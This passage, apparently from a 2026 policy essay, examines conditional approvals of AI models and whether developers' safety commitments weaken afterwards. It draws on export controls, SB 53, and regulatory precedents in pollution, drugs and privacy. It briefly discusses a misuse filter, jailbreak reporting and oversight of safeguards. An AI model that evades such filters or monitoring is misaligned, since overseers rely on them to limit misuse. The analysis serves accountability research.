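The government did not publish the second letter either, but reporters saw it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report any malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the restrictions if the company failed to meet its commitments or if circumstances changed. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) gives much the same account.

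Anthropic published its own list of four commitments on the same day:

- It would give the government early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards.
- It would quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would set up teams and provide computing power for joint research.
- It would work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

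The two lists overlap, but according to Sobhan, the letter covers "any" malicious activity, while Anthropic promised to report "significant" misuse patterns. Neither list, as published or reported, specifies the length of the government's early access or a deadline for reports. If Anthropic gave officials a week with its next model, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had kept its promise. The government also has the right to reimpose controls when "circumstances change", so it could act even if Anthropic had done everything it promised.

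The most concrete change was a new filter that Anthropic trained to block the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts more harmless programming work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both "extraordinarily strong", but there is no other public source for that finding. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes an instruction to the government's evaluators to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do.

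Fable 5 therefore returned with a stricter filter than it had at launch, so this approval strengthened a safeguard. It is less clear what would keep the filter strict. Anthropic said it would keep refining the filter to block fewer harmless requests, which is sensible, but each adjustment could also let more harmful ones through. None of its published commitments requires retesting the filter after such a change. CAISI could ask to run a test, and Anthropic has promised to share new safeguards for testing, but the only CAISI tests Anthropic described took place before Fable 5 returned.

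### GPT-5.6 and the approval that officials say they never gave

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" ability. Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant agencies had tested and approved it.

On 26 June, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had requested this, and that the company did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". OpenAI had judged that the model was below its Critical threshold for hacking and that its safeguards were ready. Its own framework would apparently have allowed a full release that day, so the government's request made the release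 more cautious than the company's commitments required.

CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The full release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a source saying that the administration had given OpenAI permission. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to release a model.

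The official is right about the text of the June order. But OpenAI had just watched the government take a competitor's best models off the market, so refusing would have taken courage. It is still hard to call the result a conditional approval in the full sense, because the government asked for a delay and some tests but does not seem to have announced any duties for OpenAI to meet afterwards. If officials later found that OpenAI had loosened the model's safeguards, they could not point to a condition it had breached, and they could not easily withdraw their approval because they deny having given it.

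### A framework that nobody outside can read

The government finished its voluntary framework by the August deadline and then kept it secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it was still unpublished when the network asked about it in September.

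Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act, as Allen (2026) announced in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The group later narrowed its request to the framework, the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse for software flaws, the identity of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for these arrangements. The two sides reached an agreement about the request in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October, the government replied that it would release nothing.

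Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reviews the government's index of 30 withheld records, which total 60 pages. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited exemptions for classified information, material that other laws keep secret, and internal deliberations.

The government has reason to keep its hacking test questions secret. If it published them, developers could train models to do well on the tests, and attackers would learn which abilities worry officials most. But these risks hardly explain why the public cannot know how many days the government gets with a model, or whether a company must report problems after release.

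Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that these steps add up to a licensing system. In October, his *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or which companies had access to it. His earlier article for the Center, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but he worries about what a president could do with unpublished rules. A president could, for example, give one political party early access to a new model, or hold back a model while a competitor in which his family had invested went ahead. The government was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had labelled a supply chain risk in February. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc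 system".

Secret conditions also make it harder to detect when safeguards are weakened, including by the government. Suppose officials told Tarn in August to retest its filter every month, then agreed in November to accept a test every six months. Tarn would still be complying fully, but its safeguards would be weaker. When Anthropic or OpenAI loosens a published framework, outsiders can at least compare the two versions.

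### The terms of OpenAI's restructuring

In 2025, OpenAI needed a different kind of permission to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that can pay investors but also has a stated public purpose. A nonprofit had controlled the business until then, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in their states. On 28 October 2025, Delaware's attorney general issued a statement that she did not object, subject to conditions, and California's signed a memorandum of understanding with the company that also set conditions.

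The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the new company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security matters, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk or stop a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee is separate from OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group.

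Delaware also barred the committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, from sitting on the company's board, though the chair may attend its meetings. Within a year, the foundation had to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who were not on the company's board. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its corporate governance.

These conditions are stronger than most of what OpenAI had promised voluntarily, because a company can rewrite its own framework but cannot quietly abolish a committee that two states insisted on. However, the conditions give the committee the power to stop a release without saying when it must do so, so a committee that never stopped one would still comply.

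Outsiders can check who sits on which board, but they can see much less of how the committee uses its power. OpenAI has withheld or delayed several models since the restructuring, which is at least consistent with a working committee. But OpenAI's head of safety systems gave the public explanation for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, and her reasons concerned the model's behaviour. It is unclear from her explanation whether the committee ordered the decision, approved it or simply heard about it. The duty of notice does not help much either, because it requires OpenAI to tell the attorneys general about changes in governance, and OpenAI could review its models less thoroughly without making any such change.

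The attorneys general would also find it very hard to withdraw their approval. Investors put in money believing they would own shares in an ordinary company, and Microsoft alone received about 27% of it. Reversing the arrangement would harm people who had broken no promise. The realistic remedy is to ask a judge to enforce a particular term. California sued OpenAI in 2026, which shows that the state is willing to take the company to court.

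### Italy's conditions for ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. In April the Garante published its conditions for letting ChatGPT return. By 30 April OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let them object to that use, help them correct or delete false information about themselves, and ask users their age. It had until the end of May to submit a plan for a proper age check, and until the end of September to put one in place. It also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media.

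OpenAI made the first changes, and ChatGPT came back in Italy on 28 April, two days before the deadline. This was about as clear as a conditional approval can be, because anyone there could check on the website whether the form for objecting was there.

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned, and in December 2024 it fined OpenAI 15 million euros. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had failed to notify the regulator of a data breach in March 2023, and had lacked a proper system for checking users' ages. Much of this happened before the suspension, so the fine is not good evidence that OpenAI's conduct got worse afterward.

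OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. It appealed to a court in Rome, which suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The regulator took 20 months to impose the fine, whereas its block produced visible changes in four weeks. But blocking ChatGPT was much easier in 2023 than it would be now, because the product was four months old and few Italian businesses depended on it.

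### Cruise's robotaxi permit

Cruise, owned by General Motors, needed approval from two California agencies to run driverless taxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided whether the cars could use the roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decided whether Cruise could charge for rides. In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise to run a paid service in San Francisco at all hours. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had the company halve its fleet while the agency investigated.

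On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV says Cruise did not show its officials footage of the dragging, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the whole video but a poor internet connection had interfered, and that nobody had described the dragging aloud.

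The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Cruise also paid penalties, including $112,500 to the commission and $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator for incomplete crash reports. These sums were trivial for a business that had cost General Motors billions, so losing the permit mattered far more. The suspension caused little trouble for everyone else, because San Franciscans could take another taxi.

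The case also shows how much a regulator can depend on the company it regulates. The DMV had a strict rule on reporting crashes, but the most important evidence was footage from Cruise's cameras. The DMV found out about it because a second agency had seen it. An AI developer holds even more of the evidence, since misuse of a model may leave no trace outside the company's logs.

### Medical devices that change after approval

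AI developers' frameworks often leave it unclear which updates need new tests. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) partly addresses this problem for medical devices by letting companies submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. A company that makes software for spotting strokes on brain scans, for example, would list the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what result counts as a pass, and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. Changes outside the plan may need a new application.

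This helps separate adaptation from erosion. The company and the FDA agree on what counts as a justified change before either knows whether the company will need it, so the company cannot invent a convenient test later. Tarn could do the same for its biology filter. A plan agreed in March might let it loosen the filter without a fresh review if the new version still blocks 99% of a fixed set of dangerous requests, and require a review for any other loosening. A plan like this would be much harder to write for a whole general-purpose model, because nobody can list in advance everything its next version might do.

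Follow-up is the weaker part of the system. Companies mostly keep the test results for each planned change in their own records, which the FDA can inspect. Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the public summaries for 692 AI devices and found that only 9% mentioned a forward-looking study of the device's performance after approval. A summary can leave out work a company does later, so the true share may be higher.

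Recalls give some idea of how devices perform in use. Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total, about 43% of them within a year of authorisation. Companies and the FDA do act on problems they find, but recall counts leave out devices that slowly got worse without anyone noticing, a failure that regular retesting would catch.

### Which conditions could be enforced

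| Case | Were the conditions specific? | Who checked? | Could the authority take approval back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Mostly not, and the letter is unpublished | CAISI, before the full return | Yes, though the legal basis is disputed |
| GPT-5.6 | Only for the limited first release | CAISI, before the full release | Unclear, since officials deny giving approval |
| OpenAI's restructuring | Yes on board seats and powers, less so on their use | Attorneys general, largely in private | Very hard to undo, but courts could enforce terms |
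| ChatGPT in Italy | Yes, with dates | The Garante, and anyone who used the site | Yes, and it had already blocked the service once |
| Cruise | Yes on reporting, less so on safe driving | The DMV, relying heavily on Cruise's footage | Yes, within 22 days of the crash |
| AI medical devices | Yes, for each planned change | Mostly the companies, with FDA inspections | Yes, and recalls are also possible |

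Italy comes closest to meeting all three tests, but its conditions were easy to meet and compliance was easy to see. Nobody has yet attached conditions of that kind to the safeguards that matter most for catastrophic risks. The US government has shown that it can withdraw a leading model within days, which is more power than any other authority in the table has used against an AI developer. But a company that does not know exactly what would trigger a withdrawal has more reason to stay on good terms with officials than to keep its filter working. A published duty to retest the filter would tie the threat of withdrawal to how well the filter works.

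Partial restrictions may also be more useful than complete ones. California halved Cruise's fleet before it suspended the permits, and Commerce let Mythos 5 return to listed organisations first. Suppose Tarn's regulator could limit Tarn-4 to approved customers, which would cost Tarn half as much as a suspension, and would do so nine times out of ten. With a 50% chance of detection, Tarn's expected loss is about 55 million dollars, compared with 25 million from a full suspension, which the regulator is seldom willing to impose. In the earlier example with two years between gates, Tarn's reputation was worth another 74 million. Adding that brings the total to about 129 million with the partial restriction and 99 million with the full suspension, so only the partial restriction outweighs the 115 million that Tarn would gain by skipping its tests.

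## What other industries show about compliance after approval

Governments have checked on factories, workplaces and drug makers for decades, long enough for researchers to measure how companies behave between inspections and after approvals. AI has only a handful of conditional approvals, and nobody has compared similar developers under different rules. In the older industries, companies mostly behaved better when someone was checking, but sometimes only slightly.

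### Days when nobody measures the air

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses filters that collect small particles to judge whether each county's air is clean enough. Running a filter every day is expensive, so many sites run theirs only every sixth day, on dates the agency publishes in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite readings to examine air quality on the other five days.

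Between 2001 and 2013, pollution at 1,193 monitoring sites was on average 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored days, a gap about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was over 7% when a county's readings in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and almost zero when the air had recently been clean. Sites that measured every day had no gap. When a site closed, pollution rose on the days it would have taken measurements, so the gap disappeared.

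Local governments, which face penalties if their county fails, seem to be part of the explanation. On monitored days, cities were about 10% more likely to issue a warning asking people to drive less and save energy.

The average gap is small, so compliance did not collapse on unmonitored days. But the gap was largest in counties in danger of failing, where accurate readings matter most. If Tarn promised to test its biology filter on the first of every month, it could tighten the filter just for that day, and it would be most tempted to do so if it expected to fail. Choosing the date at random would make this harder. Testing more often might also help, since sites that measured every third day had a gap of under 0.3%, which could not be distinguished from zero. According to EPA figures from 1993, daily monitoring cost only about twice as much as monitoring every sixth day, and an automated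 test of an AI filter should be cheap to repeat.

Surprise visits do not solve the problem completely. Accreditation inspectors arrive at American hospitals unannounced, but the staff soon know they are there. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) found that patients admitted during inspection weeks were less likely to die within 30 days. According to Healthcare Dive, 7.03% died, compared with 7.21% of patients admitted in other weeks. The difference is small, but it suggests that hospitals could do a little better than they usually did.

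### How long the effect of an inspection lasts

In 2016 and 2017, China's central government sent teams of inspectors to each province for about a month. *Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (Karplus and Wu, 2020) tracked sulphur dioxide around 973 coal power plants in 89 cities. Levels fell by 25 to 27% during the inspections and returned to where they had been within two to three months. The later, published version reports a fall of 25 to 52% and a partial rebound of 54 to 62% on average.

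The plants could cut their sulphur dioxide emissions quickly by using scrubbers, devices fitted to their chimneys. But running scrubbers costs about a quarter of a generator's profit margin, by one estimate. Many plants probably ran theirs properly while the inspectors were in town and cut back afterwards.

Automatic monitors recorded the pollution throughout, so the central government could have seen it return, but the data did not help much without local officials who could act on it. Pollution rose soonest at state-owned plants that answered to the central government rather than the city. Karplus and Wu suggest that city officials, who had to enforce the rules once the inspectors left, struggled to control companies that outranked them.

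American workplace inspections seem to have had a longer effect. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration chose some workplaces to inspect by lottery, so researchers could compare them fairly with eligible workplaces that were not chosen. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of each in California. The Daily Herald reports that injuries were about 9% lower at the inspected workplaces over the next four years.

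In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) also estimated that a national inspection programme reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. But the team's preplanned analysis gave a weaker result. Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, reports that among 13,251 workplaces, being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. The comparison probably understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the chosen workplaces and later visited about a quarter of those not chosen.

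The contrast with China may come from the kind of safeguard. A guard fitted to a machine usually stays there after the inspector leaves, while a scrubber costs money to run every day. The researchers did not establish how the inspections reduced injuries, so this is only a guess. If it is right, an audit of Tarn would have a lasting effect on safeguards the company sets up once, such as an isolated network for its model weights. The effect would fade sooner for safeguards it has to keep paying for, such as staff to watch for misuse or the computing power that runs OpenAI's monitors.

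### Promises without penalties

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is probably the closest precedent for AI companies' voluntary commitments. The main American trade association started it in 1989, when the industry's reputation was poor. A few years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that ignored the codes, but in the programme's first decade it never did.

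King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and adjusted for each facility's size and products. Members of the industry's self-regulation programme improved no faster than other companies. In some analyses they improved more slowly, but this result was no longer significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. Companies that joined also tended to be dirtier than their competitors.

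The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period. The programme's members kept improving at about the same rate as before, while non-members improved faster than they had before 1990. Anyone who looked only at the members would have seen steady progress and might have credited the programme. Comparing members with non-members is harder in AI, because nearly all the leading developers have made similar commitments and few comparable companies have not.

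A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found worse results for pollution. It estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same researchers estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. Another method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

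An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and injure its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Companies may therefore have taken the programme seriously where it protected them. This would match the share-price studies, in which investors mostly ignored harm to strangers. An AI developer might take more care to stop a model from damaging the company's own systems than to stop a stranger from misusing it.

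King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which one study had judged highly successful. The institute twice gave its assessments to the government's nuclear regulator, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. But the nuclear industry had fewer companies and less competition, so the threat of punishment may not be the only reason its programme worked. Responsible Care became stricter in 2005, when it made independent certification compulsory for all participants, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

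### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants must hire auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compares some of the auditors' readings with repeat measurements by independent engineers. Under the usual system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors probably didn't take them.

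The researchers worked with the state's regulator to change the audit rules for about half of 473 plants over two years. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, nearly twice the usual rate. Engineers rechecked a fifth of the readings without warning, and in the second year the more accurate auditors earned more.

Auditors became 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the rules mattered more than the individual auditor's honesty. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

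METR took no fee for its Hugging Face investigation, but OpenAI still chose METR. To copy the Gujarat scheme in full, Tarn would have to let someone else choose its auditor and let a second team repeat some of the tests. It would also have to keep an exact copy of the model and its filters, because the second measurement in Gujarat typically came ten days after the first, and Tarn might have changed the filter by then.

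### Trials that drug makers promise to finish later

The FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, if the company promises a further trial to confirm that patients benefit. HCPLive describes a study of 177 of these promised trials. Of the 100 that companies had finished or should have finished by September 2021, 54 were late. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that 24 of the late trials overran by a median of 1.8 years. Among trials outside cancer, 93% were late.

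Approval itself can make a promised drug trial harder to finish, so delays don't necessarily mean that companies were stalling. Once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo. The FDA makes this point in guidance described in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*.

In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants a drug accelerated approval. According to FDA Law Blog, the agency can also set enrolment targets and has more power to withdraw a drug if the company does not pursue the trial diligently. Citeline's *FDORA Effect?* reports that ten of the 11 new products that received accelerated approval in 2023 had trials under way or finished when they were approved.

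That is encouraging, but it shows when trials start, not whether they finish on time. In the earlier study, the median trial finished 3.5 years after approval, so many of the trials for drugs approved in 2023 would only now be ending. Companies had also probably planned some of these trials before the law passed.

FDA figures for cancer drugs suggest that starting the confirmatory trial before accelerated approval speeds up full approval. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports that drugs took an average of three years to move from accelerated to full approval if the trial was already running, and 4.9 years if it started later. Part of the difference arises because a trial that begins before accelerated approval has a head start. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025)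 reports that drugs with larger benefits also gained full approval faster, so companies with better drugs may be more ready to begin the trial early.

The promised trials can reveal serious problems. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports that the cancer drug Tazverik's approvals for two diseases ended in June 2026, after a confirmatory trial found a safety problem. The drug had been on sale since 2020.

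A regulator could apply the same idea to Tarn by refusing to clear Tarn-4 until the monthly filter tests were running. Tarn would then have to set up the tests while it still needed the approval.

### Facebook's privacy order

A legally binding order can fail too. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, charged Facebook with deceiving users about their privacy, and Facebook settled in 2012 by accepting a 20-year order. The order barred Facebook from misrepresenting how much control people had over their information, and required a privacy programme that an outside assessor would review every two years.

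The FTC later alleged that Facebook had started breaking the order within months. The company's main privacy page had warned users that apps used by their friends could also receive their information. Four months after the order became final, Facebook removed the warning but continued to share the data. It announced in 2014 that it would end this kind of sharing, but the FTC said some developers kept access until 2018.

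The outside reviews did not prevent any of this. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which concluded that the company's privacy controls had worked effectively between February 2015 and February 2017. During that time, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data taken from millions of users. As in Gujarat's usual system, Facebook chose and paid its reviewer, although the FTC had to approve the choice.

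In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, then by far the largest privacy penalty ever, without admitting the allegations. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, so the order made the penalty possible. But the penalty came seven years after the order and equalled about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. Facebook's shares rose the day newspapers reported the amount, so investors had probably expected something worse.

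The FTC also tightened the order, requiring Facebook's chief executive to certify personally that the company was complying and the assessor to gather its own evidence rather than rely mainly on what managers said. In 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of failing to comply fully with the new order too. Meta disputed this.

### Where AI differs

Researchers could detect these failures because they had something to measure. Satellites can measure particles in the air, but no instrument can measure the chance that Tarn-4 will help someone make a weapon. Outsiders could run something like Zou's study on a public filter by testing it on days that Tarn does not expect, but they cannot test the security of model weights or a model that only Tarn's staff use. Safeguards that outsiders cannot test may weaken more easily than scrubbers did.

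Drug makers also seldom change a drug after approval, so a trial that finishes two years late still applies to the pills on sale. AI models change often, as the makers of AI medical devices have found. A follow-up study that took 3.5 years would probably describe a model that Tarn had already retired. But many AI tests take days or weeks and need no patients, so Tarn would have fewer good excuses for running them late.

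The biggest difference in AI's favour may be that developers face new reviews more often. A power plant can operate for decades on one approval, but Tarn needs people to trust it again every few months, which makes its reputation worth more in the incentive formula. The Chinese plants took two to three months to return to their old pollution levels. If Tarn releases models at about that pace, it will face another review just as its habits start to slip. But unless that review of Tarn-5 also covers older models still in use, the safeguards on Tarn-4 could weaken while schools and hospitals continue to rely on it.

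## Laws that hold companies to their published frameworks

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Before then, a developer that broke its own framework mostly risked bad publicity. Each company still chooses its own capability thresholds and safeguards, but the state can now fine it for departing from them.

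California settled on this approach after a stricter one failed. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have regulated the most powerful models to prevent catastrophic harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts to propose an alternative, which led to SB 53. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened SB 53 as well.

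### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting both the first training run and later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Tarn's revenue is $20 billion, well above that threshold.

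A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on ten subjects. These include how it sets thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased model weights and manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The company must describe its approach to each subject, but the law sets no minimum standard. Tarn might meet the requirement on outside assessors by writing that it decides case by case whether to invite outside testers.

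Under SB 53, a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers had already promised in Seoul in 2024 to explain such changes, but nobody could fine them if they didn't. A company that dropped outside tests today, as xAI did in 2025, would have to give the public a reason if the framework it published under SB 53 had promised those tests. However, the law does not define "material", and the justification does not have to convince any official.

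The 30 days also apparently let a company change a rule and release a model that passed under it before outsiders learn about the change. Tarn, for example, could raise its biology threshold on 1 March, release Tarn-4 on 2 March, and explain the change at the end of the month.

By the day it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It can do this in a system card. The same duty applies to a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, but each company describes in its own framework how it decides which modifications qualify. Google and its critics could therefore have much the same argument over the next version of Deep Think.

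The ban on false statements may be the most useful part of the law for detecting commitments that weaken after release. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. If Tarn stopped its monthly filter test but told customers that the tests continued, it would have broken its framework and lied about it. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

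Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office summaries of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public cannot request these reports. From 2027, the office will publish yearly figures that combine the incidents without naming companies, so readers won't be able to tell whether one developer's record is getting worse.

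### How much a violation costs

The fine under SB 53 depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty section names only large developers, so a smaller company that trains a very powerful model has to report incidents and tell the truth, but faces no fine under SB 53 if it fails to.

Tarn's maximum fine depends on how a court would count violations, which the law does not explain. If a court treated each of the 42 days of testing that Tarn skipped in the earlier example as a separate violation, the maximum would rise from $1 million to $42 million, still well below the $115 million that Tarn gained. The court case and the publicity might harm Tarn more than the fine, since a judge's finding that it broke its commitment would be hard to dismiss as a critic's opinion.

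SB 53 also bars companies from punishing some employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain managers and colleagues that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. Once an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must meet a demanding standard, proving by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

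But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group. An engineer who maintains Tarn's servers and notices that the monthly test has stopped might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law could still help. SB 53 also leaves independent evaluators off the list of people to whom an employee can safely report, so it would not protect an employee simply for telling METR about a problem. Korbak says that OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR.

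### Lawful ways to promise less

Suppose Tarn's framework promises a monthly test of its biology filter, and Tarn later finds the tests a nuisance. It cannot simply stop running them, but it can publish a new version that promises tests "at appropriate intervals", give a reason for the change, and then run one a year. Tarn will have complied with SB 53 throughout, because it always followed the framework in force.

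The law deals fairly well with safety commitments that weaken after approval or release. Its central weakness is that it does much less to stop a company from weakening the text of its framework beforehand. Tarn's justification must be truthful, so if Tarn blamed new research for a change it made to save money, the attorney general could accuse it of misleading the public. Proving that would probably require Tarn's internal emails.

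Tarn could also publish a thin framework from the start. The law gives it some reason to, because a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. It could then put its more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy, which the law would not require it to follow.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. The company said the compliance framework would meet its legal duties in California and elsewhere, while the voluntary policy would describe what Anthropic thought best practice should be, even where that went further than the law or differed from it.

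A sensible argument for a separate voluntary policy is that it lets a company try a demanding rule and drop it if it works badly. If every experimental promise became legally binding, a careful company might stop making such promises. Anthropic's lawyers would presumably have advised vaguer deadlines if each lapse in its policy's first year could have led to a fine.

The law protects the less ambitious promises. SB 53's rule on justifying changes applies to Anthropic's compliance framework, but SaferAI found the company's voluntary policy more comprehensive. In February 2026, two months after publishing the compliance framework, Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy and dropped its general promise to pause. That rewrite did not by itself trigger the rule. Anthropic gave detailed reasons anyway, but a company could probably have given none.

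A second document can be stricter in some respects. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, has no marginal-risk clause, so OpenAI would find it harder to use a rival's carelessness as an excuse. The ban on false statements also covers anything a company says about catastrophic risk, including in a voluntary policy. But it might not cover a promise that a company made sincerely in January and abandoned in June, because the promise was not false when the company made it.

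Dean Ball, a policy analyst formerly at the Foundation for American Innovation and now at OpenAI, has defended letting companies set their own standards, arguing that standards fixed in statute would become outdated. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, similarly calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

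The history of companies' own frameworks gives this argument some support. If California had written Anthropic's abandoned sixfold safety margin into law, developers might still be producing meaningless estimates of it. Legislators also take much longer than companies to correct a mistake.

Ball's argument is less convincing as a defence of letting companies lower their standards without anyone's agreement. A law can leave the technical details to the company and still require someone else to approve changes, as the FDA does for updates to medical devices. How quickly a standard could be modernised would then depend on how quickly the reviewer worked. Ball could fairly reply that few government offices have the staff to judge such changes, and that a slow or timid reviewer could leave bad rules in place.

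### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and Illinois followed with S.B. 315 in mid-2026. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) describes the Illinois law as based on the other two, and AEI finds that all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

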